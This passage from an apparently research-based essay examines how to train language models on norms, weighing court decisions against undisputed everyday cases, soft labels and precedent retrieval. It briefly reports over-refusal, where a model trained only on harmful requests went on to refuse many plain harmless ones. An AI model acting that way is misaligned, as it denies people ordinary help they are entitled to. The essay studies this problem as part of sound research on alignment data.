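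The third experiment was about a $2.99 fee that a company hid in the small print after promising there would be no fee. Like lay people, all eight models gave their highest rating to whether a court would enforce the fee, a lower one to whether the customer had truly agreed to it, and the lowest to whether it was fair. In their exact ratings, five models were closer to lay people and three to legally trained respondents, but with so few models, that split could easily be due to chance.

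These results support the claim that models know more about ordinary moral judgment than court decisions could teach them. They provide less support for the claim that models know how people ordinarily behave, because the story in the negligence experiment stated how many people take the precaution. A model could react correctly to "90% of people" without any idea of the true percentage for handrails or smoke alarms.

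### When models turn a standard into a rule

In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco asked people and models to name an amount without giving them a figure to react to. They recruited 500 people online and asked about half of them what amount would be legally reasonable in 25 situations, such as how much notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. They asked the other half for the ideal amount. They then asked 26 models the questions about reasonable amounts, 20 times each.

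The typical answers were often close, but some differed widely.

| Reasonable amount | Median answer from people | Median answer from models |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Wait before a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |
| Share of a car maker's profits spent on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |
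| Ban on working for a competitor | 6 months | 12 months |

Patel and colleagues read these gaps as a possible tendency to favour governments and companies, but some of the gaps may instead come from legal texts. US immigration law generally gives the government 90 days to remove someone after a final order, the same as the models' median answer. Almost every model also gave 24 hours as the notice a landlord should provide, a figure found in many American housing laws. The study did not test this explanation, which would not account for all of the gaps. If it is correct, the models were repeating legal rules, while the researchers wanted to know what people consider reasonable.

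The models' answers to the landlord question also varied little. People disagreed about what was reasonable, but the models treated a flexible standard as if it were a fixed rule. The spread of answers differed significantly between people and models on 20 of the 25 questions, often because the models' answers were much more tightly clustered. Some clustering is inevitable when the same model answers 20 times, but these answers came from 26 models made by six companies. A developer who wants a system to recognise contested cases therefore cannot assume that it has already learned from general text where people disagree.

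### Models that predict how judges vote

Researchers have trained many models on court judgments, most often to predict outcomes. The European Court of Human Rights is a popular subject because its decisions set out the facts, the articles of the European Convention on Human Rights that a state allegedly violated, and the result. *The Judge Variable* (2025) recounts that a 2016 study by Aletras and colleagues reported 79% accuracy on 584 cases; the court had found violations in half of them. Critics who applied similar methods to larger collections consistently got lower accuracy. In 2019, neural networks trained on about 11,000 cases reached up to 82%.

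Those scores count every judgment as either right or wrong. Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2024), in *Through the Lens of Split Vote*, added the judges' votes to a collection of about 11,000 cases. Because some cases involved several articles, there were 17,604 separate votes, and the judges disagreed in only about 7% of them. When seven-judge panels split, only one judge dissented about 60% of the time.

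At least in this court, judges usually agreed on the result, which is an important qualification to the idea that court records consist mostly of contested cases. Unanimous cases may still have been hard for the parties to predict, and the judges may have reached some of that agreement through discussion. But many unanimous cases are probably boundary cases or easy ones.

The researchers trained LegalBERT, a small language model specialised in legal text, on cases from 2001 to 2016 and tested it on cases from 2017 to 2019. They scored its predictions on a scale from 0 to 100 that penalises both missed violations and violations wrongly predicted. LegalBERT scored 69.3 on unanimous votes and 53.7 on split votes. The overall score of 68.0 barely reflects the weaker result on split votes because the test had 1,463 unanimous votes and only 112 split ones.

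Xu and colleagues also measured how much the facts of a case helped. They trained a second copy of the model without showing it any facts, so that it could learn only how common each outcome was. They then calculated

usefulness of the facts = log₂(chance given to the real outcome with the facts / chance without them)

The average was 0.77 for unanimous votes and −0.12 for split ones. If the second copy gave the real outcome a 50% chance, these averages would mean that the model that had read the facts gave it an 85% chance in unanimous cases and 46% in split ones. In split cases, the model that had read the facts predicted the outcome slightly worse than the copy that knew only how often each outcome occurs.

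Contested cases were therefore usually hard for the model too. But among cases with split votes, how hard the model found a case had almost no relation to how evenly the judges were divided (a correlation of −0.07). So a developer could not find the most contested cases by looking for the ones the model finds hardest.

Judges disagreed more when the applicant belonged to a vulnerable group, such as children or prisoners, and when the accused state had a high democracy score. They disagreed slightly less in cases the Court designates as key. Experts consulted for the study suggested that the Court prefers to designate cases on which the judges agreed, because a divided decision would invite further challenges. A developer who trained a model only on key cases might therefore show it too little disagreement.

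### Teaching a model how much judges disagree

Xu and colleagues tried to teach a model about split votes by training it on soft labels, such as 57% when four of seven judges find a violation. For split votes, the average distance between the model's probabilities and the judges' votes fell only from 41.0 to 40.7 percentage points. A model that is 98% sure of a violation when the judges voted four to three, for example, is off by 41 points. Soft labels did reduce the number of extremely confident predictions in divided cases, but the model's score for predicting outcomes on all votes also fell, from 68.0 to 65.2.

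The small improvement is less surprising given how few votes were split. If every split were six to one, the soft labels would differ from ordinary ones by 14 percentage points in 7% of cases, an average of 1 point across all cases. The experiment shows that soft labels do little when contested cases are rare in the training data. They might do more in a collection with many evenly divided votes.

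A second method, temperature scaling, makes all of a model's predictions less extreme by the same factor. It cut the average calibration error, the gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right, from about 24 points to 3. But the distance between the predictions and the judges' votes rose from 26 to 37 points, because the method pushed predictions towards an even split even where the judges had been unanimous. A model's confidence can therefore match its accuracy while its predictions give a false impression of how much judges disagree.

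LegalBERT is much smaller than current systems. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) reports results for three larger models on summaries of real cases that had divided the judges. GPT-4o chose the winning side 54% of the time, Claude 3.5 53% and Gemini 1.5 46%, so none did much better than chance. The three agreed with one another more often than with the court, perhaps because the summaries favoured one side or because similar training data gave the models similar tendencies. Newer models may do better than these, which date from 2024, but even a perfect lawyer could not reliably predict a decision on which competent judges disagree.

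A model can give a plausible explanation and still make the wrong prediction. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), human reviewers rated how comprehensively models reasoned about cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Across 60 rated answers, comprehensiveness had almost no relation to whether the model correctly predicted the court's decision (a correlation of 0.08). However, the three reviewers barely agreed with one another about comprehensiveness, so the study could easily have missed a real relationship.

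### From predicting judgments to judging ordinary conduct

All of these tests use cases that somebody took to court, so they cannot show how a model would judge conduct that nobody complained about. The tasks themselves also depend on a complaint. Xu and colleagues, for example, gave their model a list of the articles the applicant accused the state of violating, and the model had to decide whether the accusation was correct. There is no such list for conduct that nobody has challenged, such as a routine traffic stop.

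Suppose a developer used a model with 79% accuracy to look for human rights violations in 10,000 police encounters, 10 of which involved violations. If its accuracy were the same for violations and lawful encounters, it would find about 8 of the violations and wrongly flag about 2,100 lawful encounters. Fewer than one flag in 250 would be correct. The same model could have looked quite good on a test set where half the cases were violations.

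The assumption of equal accuracy may be too pessimistic, since most lawful encounters are probably much easier to judge than anything that reaches the court. It may also be too optimistic, since Xu and colleagues cite earlier work showing that such models rely heavily on superficial clues with no legal relevance. A phrase that often accompanies violations in judgments might appear just as often in descriptions of harmless encounters. Researchers would have to test the model on ordinary encounters to find out, because a higher score on court cases would not show how accurately it judges them.

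If a model accurately predicts unanimous decisions in cases it has never seen, it has learned something about how the court treats similar facts. It is harder to extend that result to situations unlike any case in the collection.

### Looking up past decisions instead of training on them

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and show it past decisions when it has to judge a new case. Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Case Law Grounding*, tested this approach against giving the model written rules. Their procedure works as follows:

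1. A program converts the new case and all the past cases into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then retrieves the 15 past cases most similar to the new one.
2. The language model looks at each retrieved case separately and decides whether it is relevant as a precedent.
3. The program adopts the most common decision among the relevant precedents. If there is a tie, it follows the tied precedent most similar to the new case.

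The researchers also ran a version in which people selected the precedents. Both versions had to predict whether moderators would keep or remove comments in three Reddit communities, and how two groups of people would rate the toxicity of social media posts from 1 to 5. The correct answer was the moderators' actual decision or the group's average rating rounded to a whole number.

In four of the five groups, precedents led to significantly more accurate decisions than rules did. The improvement was 21 to 33 percentage points for the language model (GPT-4 Turbo) and 16 to 23 points for people. The exception was r/AmItheAsshole, a forum for moral judgments about personal conflicts, where the model's 11-point gain was not statistically significant. The task there was to predict how moderators treated comments, and moderators tended to leave comments up even when it was unclear whether the rules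 allowed them.

Part of the gain on toxicity may come from the rating scale. A model can learn from a group's past ratings whether that group would give a rude joke a 2 or a 3, but it cannot learn this from a list of signs of toxicity. This would not explain the gains on moderation, where the only choices were to keep or remove a comment.

The gains also depended on making the precedents binding, since reading similar cases was not enough to bring people into line with the group's standards. After reading the precedents, participants gave their own final decision, which could differ from the precedents they had selected. In the four groups where binding precedents helped, these free decisions were not significantly more accurate than decisions based on rules.

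Adding precedents generally improved accuracy up to a point. Accuracy levelled off after about three precedents for one of the toxicity groups, five for the coronavirus community and ten for the games community. With only one or three precedents, results were less predictable, probably because a single misleading case could decide the outcome.

These results are encouraging for teaching norms through cases, but they provide little evidence about teaching norms through disputes. Chen and Zhang drew their precedents at random from collections of moderation decisions and toxicity ratings, so a decision could become a precedent without anyone contesting it. The collections also represented ordinary life imperfectly, because the researchers chose communities that didn't strongly favour keeping or removing comments, whereas moderators probably leave most comments alone. The test cases came from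 the same collections, so the reported accuracy applies to that mix of cases.

The procedure could go badly wrong if all the precedents are disputed cases. Suppose a developer uses only appealed decisions, both removals and refusals to remove, and asks about the comment "Thanks, that was helpful". The program always retrieves the 15 most similar precedents, however different they are from the comment. If the model correctly labels them all irrelevant, the program treats them as tied and follows the most similar one. If that one is a sarcastic "thanks" that moderators removed, the program would remove the friendly comment too, even though the model made no mistake. If the precedents also included ordinary comments, the program would probably find a harmless thank-you and keep the new comment.

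### How to test the effect of undisputed cases

The most direct test would be to train two copies of the same language model on equal amounts of data, one on disputes alone and the other on a mixture of disputes and undisputed cases. Both would then judge ordinary situations that neither had seen and estimate how often people breach the norm. A third copy, with no further training, would show what the model already knew from general text. If defenders of court decisions are right about this background knowledge, the copy trained on disputes should judge ordinary conduct about as well as the other two.

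None of the studies of legal material above makes this comparison. Xu and colleagues trained and tested only on court cases, Chen and Zhang did not train a model, and Arbel and Patel's team studied models that were already trained, so they could not vary the training.

The closest evidence comes from two of the earlier training experiments. After Gupta and colleagues trained a model only on harmful requests, it refused many plain, harmless ones. The model's earlier training on general text did not prevent this, though court decisions are less one-sided than that set of hard cases.

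By contrast, the model that De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained only on dilemmas could still handle clear scenarios, as defenders of court decisions would predict. But that training rewarded good arguments instead of fixed verdicts, so a developer who trains on verdicts cannot assume the same result.

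## How a training set could combine ordinary and contested cases

A developer who wants to train a model on both court decisions and undisputed cases first has to find the undisputed cases. Several kinds of records contain them, or at least easier disputes than the ones judges write about at length.

### Where to find undisputed cases

Settlements are plentiful, but the parties often keep them confidential, and they usually record a payment but no verdict. If a shop pays an injured customer $5,000, a learner cannot tell whether it paid because it was at fault or because a trial would have cost $20,000.

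Courts' routine decisions include verdicts. At the European Court of Human Rights, as Xu and colleagues explain, cases covered by well-established case law go to a committee of three judges instead of a chamber of seven. US appeals courts issue many "unpublished" opinions, which people can usually read but which do not bind later courts. These opinions often apply settled law to familiar facts. But they tend to be short, so they may omit facts that a learner needs, and they cover only disputes that someone took to court.

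Administrative decisions cover more of ordinary life. A planning office that approves 900 of 1,000 house extensions has a record of 900 plans that followed the rules. But approvals rarely include reasons, and the record leaves out people who built without applying.

Compliance guidance, such as a regulator's leaflet on shop safety, describes ordinary situations directly, but it tends to recommend more than the law requires. If the law requires reasonable checks and the leaflet recommends one every 15 minutes, a model may learn that checking every 20 minutes is a breach. The leaflet also doesn't record how many shops follow it.

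Developers have mostly relied on people's descriptions of everyday life for norms that no official body oversees. But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that most of the judgments in Delphi's training data came from educated people in the United States. Their idea of an ordinary debt or wedding may not hold elsewhere. Such descriptions also suffer from reporting bias.

A random sample of what people did, such as entries from a delivery log, avoids that problem and can show the base rate. But someone then has to add the verdicts, and many kinds of conduct are not logged.

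### Making easy variants of a decided case

Developers can also make easy cases out of hard ones. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Case Repositories*, propose a suitable procedure, which they tried out on questions that people might ask an AI system about legal problems:

1. They collected 33 starting questions, many from a Reddit forum for legal advice.
2. In six online workshops, 20 legal experts discussed which kinds of answer would be appropriate and which facts affected their choice.
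3. A language model, GPT-4, rewrote the questions, changing one of those facts at a time.
4. Members of the public rate possible answers to the new questions and repair any question that makes no sense.

One question came from the owner of a mobile game company that sells its users' data. The experts wanted to know whether the advertisers in the games collected data too. The model wrote one version in which the advertisers collected no data, one in which they collected data but kept it to themselves, and one in which they shared it with the company.

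Feng and colleagues wanted to cover more situations, but a developer could use the same method to produce easy cases by changing a fact until nobody doubts the answer. In an invented negligence case, a shopper slips on spilled juice in a supermarket and breaks her wrist. The juice had been on the floor for 20 minutes, no employee had noticed it, and staff had last checked the aisle 30 minutes before the fall. Three judges find the supermarket liable, two to one.

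| Fact | Original case | Variant | Intended answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on the floor | 20 minutes | 10 seconds | Not liable |
| What staff knew | Nobody had noticed the juice | An employee saw it 15 minutes earlier and walked past | Liable |
| Cause of the fall | The juice | The shopper's own untied shoelace | Not liable |
| Last check of the aisle | 30 minutes earlier | The day before | Liable |

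Finding the right value may take several attempts. If the juice had been there for five minutes, lawyers might still disagree, so the developer would have to shorten the time further.

The variants teach a model roughly how each fact matters. They also include cases on both sides of a norm's boundary, like the one-to-one mixture that Gupta and colleagues used to reduce over-refusal.

Someone other than the model that wrote the variants should check the labels. A lawyer might object that the last variant is not an easy case. Even a shop that checked every half hour could have missed a spill only 20 minutes old, so the lack of checks may not have caused the fall. The developer could show each variant to several lawyers, without the intended answer, and accept it as easy only if they all agree. For a social norm, people who live by that norm would review the variants instead.

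Three checkers are too few to catch most mistakes. If lawyers in general would split 80 to 20 over a variant, three lawyers would still all agree 52% of the time, while ten would all agree only 11%.

Changing one fact can also alter the meaning of another. If the juice had been on the floor for three hours, the employee who checked the aisle 30 minutes before the fall must have missed it. The shop would be liable, but a model could not learn from this case whether the reason was the delay or the careless check.

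Caputo (2026) objects more generally, in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, that because experts choose which facts to vary, the cases can teach only the considerations those experts already had in mind. He would let the public choose the principles and a language model explore the variations. But he also describes language models as majoritarian, meaning they reproduce the most common view in their training data, so a model could overlook unusual considerations too. In Holleman's land dispute, an expert and a model might both have missed N's unpopularity, since nobody mentioned it in court.

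Little direct evidence supports the method either. Caputo notes that nobody had used the case repository to train a model when he wrote. The best support comes from the refusal experiments. Variants also cannot correct a false base rate. All four stories in the table include a fall, although most shopping trips do not.

### Keeping the spread of verdicts

The original supermarket case needs a soft label. If 60 of 100 informed people would find the shop liable, a soft label records the 60 to 40 split, while a majority label records only "liable".

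The usual training loss, called cross-entropy, works with either label. If *q* is the probability that the model gives to "liable", the loss for this case is

soft label: −[0.6 × ln *q* + 0.4 × ln(1 − *q*)]

majority label: −ln *q*

| Probability the model gives to "liable" | Loss with the soft label | Loss with the majority label |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 60% | 0.673 | 0.511 |
| 90% | 0.984 | 0.105 |
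| 99% | 1.848 | 0.010 |

With the soft label, the loss is lowest when the model predicts 60% and much higher when the model is almost certain. With the majority label, the loss keeps falling as the model becomes more certain of the majority verdict. A developer could also include all 100 verdicts as separate training items, which gives the same average loss as the soft label.

In *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of label on three datasets where people often disagreed. They trained a small classifier on top of a larger model that they left unchanged, and repeated each comparison ten times. They used KL divergence to measure how far the classifier's probabilities were from the spread of human answers. KL divergence is the amount by which the soft-label loss exceeds its minimum. For a model that gives 90% in the table above, it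 is 0.984 − 0.673, or 0.311.

| Task | People per item | Accuracy, majority label | Accuracy, soft label | KL divergence, majority label | KL divergence, soft label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 100 | 51.8% | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.319 |
| How polite is this text? | 6.7 on average | 52.0% | 52.0% | 0.430 | 0.361 |
| What does this ambiguous photograph show? | 50 | 78.5% | 78.1% | 0.596 | 0.406 |

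Soft labels brought the predictions closer to the human answers on all three tasks without a significant loss of accuracy. Singh and colleagues put the average reduction in KL divergence at 32%, but the reductions in the table are 13%, 16% and 32%, which average about 20%. The reduction was 16% on the politeness task, which is the closest of the three to learning a norm.

The classifiers also became better at identifying which items divided people, though the absolute gain was small. On the sentence task, the correlation between the model's uncertainty and people's disagreement rose from 0.13 to 0.28. All three were classification tasks, so the results may not carry over to a language model that writes its own answers.

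These gains are larger than the one Xu and colleagues found with judges' votes, probably because Singh's team chose data with much more disagreement. Soft labels are therefore worth the expense mainly for the contested cases in a training set.

The accuracy of a soft label depends on the sample of people behind it. If 6 of 10 people find the shop liable, the standard error of that share is about 15 percentage points, so a majority of the wider population could easily find it not liable. With 100 people, the standard error falls to about 5 points. A panel of three judges is even weaker evidence than a sample of 10 of how lawyers in general would divide.

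A soft label also doesn't record who disagreed. If 40% of people dissent in each case, they might be the same people every time because they hold a different moral view, or they might change from case to case. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) preserves some of this information by grouping people who tend to give similar answers and modelling each group. On several subjective language tasks, this predicted answers better than training on majority labels or modelling every person separately.

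Many datasets still discard disagreement between the people who label them. Three people judged 100 everyday dilemmas for *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026). They agreed almost perfectly about what would be best for the person described, scoring 0.92 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. They agreed much less about which action to prefer, scoring 0.32 and 0.36 in two versions of the task. The researchers then settled the differences by majority vote, so a model trained on the resulting labels could not learn which dilemmas had divided people.

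### Disagreement in preference data

People often disagree about the pairs of answers used in preference training, too. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, recovered the individual judgments behind two public datasets of about 10,000 and 12,000 pairs. People disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. In 11% and 15% of pairs, respectively, some people strongly preferred one answer while others strongly preferred the other.

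Carelessness explained only a small part of the disagreement. In the diverging pairs that the team examined by hand, errors in the answers played a role in 14% of cases in one dataset and 24% in the other. Length was a much more common cause, at 38% and 44%, and unclear requests caused about a fifth of the disagreements. Disagreements about whether to refuse a request at all, which are closer to moral questions, accounted for about 5%. Most of the disagreements were differences of taste, so the datasets would not provide much material on contested norms.

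Developers often use such data to train a reward model, which scores answers to guide another model's training. Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models could recognise the pairs that had strongly divided people. They measured the chance that a model would rank a divisive pair as more divisive than one on which people agreed, so guessing would give 0.5. Standard reward models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, whether the team trained them on the majority's choice or on every individual judgment.

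One reason may be that a standard reward model gives each answer a single number. Two answers with the same number might both seem fine to everyone, or each might delight half of the readers and annoy the rest. The team therefore trained models that predict a spread of scores for each answer. The two best versions scored between 0.58 and 0.65 at finding divisive pairs and were about as accurate as standard models at predicting which answer people preferred. A developer could use such a model to choose cases that need more human verdicts, but it isn't accurate enough to replace them.

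### Dividing the work between training and use

A developer could also present the easy cases first, but the choice of cases probably matters more than their order. Starting with easy cases makes sense for a learner that has no idea of the norm, because a few boundary cases can mislead it. A language model trained on text about shops and accidents already has some idea of it, and Gao and colleagues found that sorting easy pairs by difficulty worked no better than shuffling them.

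A developer can also train the model on ordinary cases and let it look up contested ones when it needs them, as in Chen and Zhang's procedure. The developer can then replace an overruled precedent without retraining the model, and anyone who doubts a decision can inspect the precedents behind it. The collection the model searches still needs some ordinary cases, unless the model first decides whether the question calls for a precedent.

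Caputo combines cases with written principles. In Constitutional AI, a training method developed by Anthropic, a model judges answers against principles such as fairness. Caputo objects that a word like "fair" leaves the interpretation to the model, which takes it from its training data in ways that nobody can easily predict. He proposes to fill in the principles with decided edge cases, roughly as follows:

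1. Members of the public discuss and choose principles.
2. A language model invents situations that test what each principle means.
3. The participants decide whether the principle applies in each situation and explain why.
4. Their decisions become fixed points from which a model can reason about new cases.

When a situation involves several principles, Caputo treats an answer as especially useful if people who started from different principles all reach it, because a model can rely on that answer without settling which principle is right. He takes this idea from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who calls such results "incompletely theorized agreements". When people disagree, a developer could keep the split as a soft label.

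Edge cases can clarify a principle only if the model already understands its ordinary applications. Caputo's design relies on general text for that understanding. If the model invents only difficult situations, the participants would not notice gaps in its grasp of ordinary ones. Adding some easy situations to the second step would take little extra work. Caputo says that his proposals still need experiments.

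The closest experiment is in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which compared a long list of detailed safety rules with a short general principle accompanied by example cases. Models trained on reasoning based on the short principle and cases were safer and more helpful than those trained on reasoning based on the long rules, though still somewhat less helpful than models with no safety training.

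The results were less favourable when the researchers put the material in the instructions at the time of use. The cases again worked better than the long rules, but two of the three models were easier to trick in nearly every test than without such instructions. Jin and colleagues did not test the short principle without the cases, so some of the advantage may come from brevity. They also did not compare edge cases with ordinary ones.

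### Testing ordinary and contested cases separately

An average over all test cases can hide a serious decline on ordinary ones. Suppose a developer tests a model on 500 ordinary cases and 500 contested ones, scoring each set from 0 to 100. The ordinary score is the percentage of correct answers. Training on contested cases raises the contested score from 60 to 70 and lowers the ordinary score from 96 to 90, so the average rises from 78 to 80. But if 9,900 of every 10,000 real situations are ordinary, the model now makes 990 mistakes in them instead of 396.

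*Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) found a weakness of this kind in relationship advice. The study compared how often models and the top comments in an online forum favoured leaving. The gap was 0.17 where at least half of the commenters favoured leaving and 0.34 where at least 80% did, which included cases of clear abuse. The models were therefore furthest from the commenters where the commenters agreed most. This does not prove the models wrong, since people on the forum may be too quick to recommend a break-up, but an overall average would have hidden the pattern.

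The two test sets also need different scores. On ordinary cases, a developer can count correct answers. On contested ones, *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) suggests it is better to ask the model about a dilemma as many times as there are human verdicts, then compare how often the model and the people accept the action. If 60% of people find an action acceptable and the model accepts it 95 times out of 100, the gap is 35 points. A model that answered at random would do well on evenly divided cases, so the contested set should also include splits such as 80 to 20.

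Using another language model as the judge would hide the disagreement in contested cases. Zhang and colleagues found that, in one dataset, a judge model named a winner in 74% of the pairs that divided people and 73% of the pairs on which people agreed. They also examined the 50 most divisive prompts in a public test. For 21 of these, the disagreement was about whether to comply or refuse, and the judge always preferred the answer that complied. A developer who relied on such scores would train the model to take one side.

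The ordinary test cases should come from a random sample of real situations, because a test set made from one-fact variants would miss the same situations the variants miss. A developer should also keep all variants of a case together, in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise a model that memorized the supermarket case in training could pass a test on one of its variants without having learned the norm.

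### An illustrative mixture of 1,000 items

The following allocation is an example for the norm that shops should take reasonable care to keep their floors safe. No experiment has tested these numbers. The first column of figures is a starting point for a developer with no single priority, and each of the other columns adapts it to a particular aim.

| Type of item | No single priority | Verdicts | Ordinary conduct | Disagreement |
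|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ordinary situations, with verdicts | 400 | 250 | 800 | 200 |
| Easy one-fact variants | 250 | 300 | 100 | 100 |
| Boundary cases with an agreed answer | 200 | 350 | 50 | 100 |
| Contested cases with soft labels | 150 | 100 | 50 | 600 |

If the aim is to reach the right verdict, boundary cases make up the largest share of the training set because they show most precisely where the line is. The easy variants show how each fact matters, and the ordinary situations help prevent mistakes far from the line.

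To represent ordinary conduct, a training set needs mostly random situations. Suppose 800 of 1,000 items are sampled at random and shops breach the norm in 2% of such situations. The sample would include about 16 breaches, and the developer could estimate the rate to within about one percentage point. The other 200 items, chosen deliberately, help the model recognise breaches but distort the overall proportion. If half of them are breaches, the whole set contains about 12% breaches instead of 2%. The developer should therefore record where each item came from and calculate the base rate from the random items alone. Importance weights could also correct the proportions, but their effect may fade during training.

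The number of verdicts per case matters as much as the number of cases when mapping disagreement. Collecting 10 verdicts on each of the 600 contested cases would take 6,000 verdicts. This would show which kinds of accident tend to divide people, though the split for any single case would be rough. Collecting 100 verdicts on each of 60 cases would take the same total and measure each split to within about 10 percentage points, but would cover far fewer kinds of accident.
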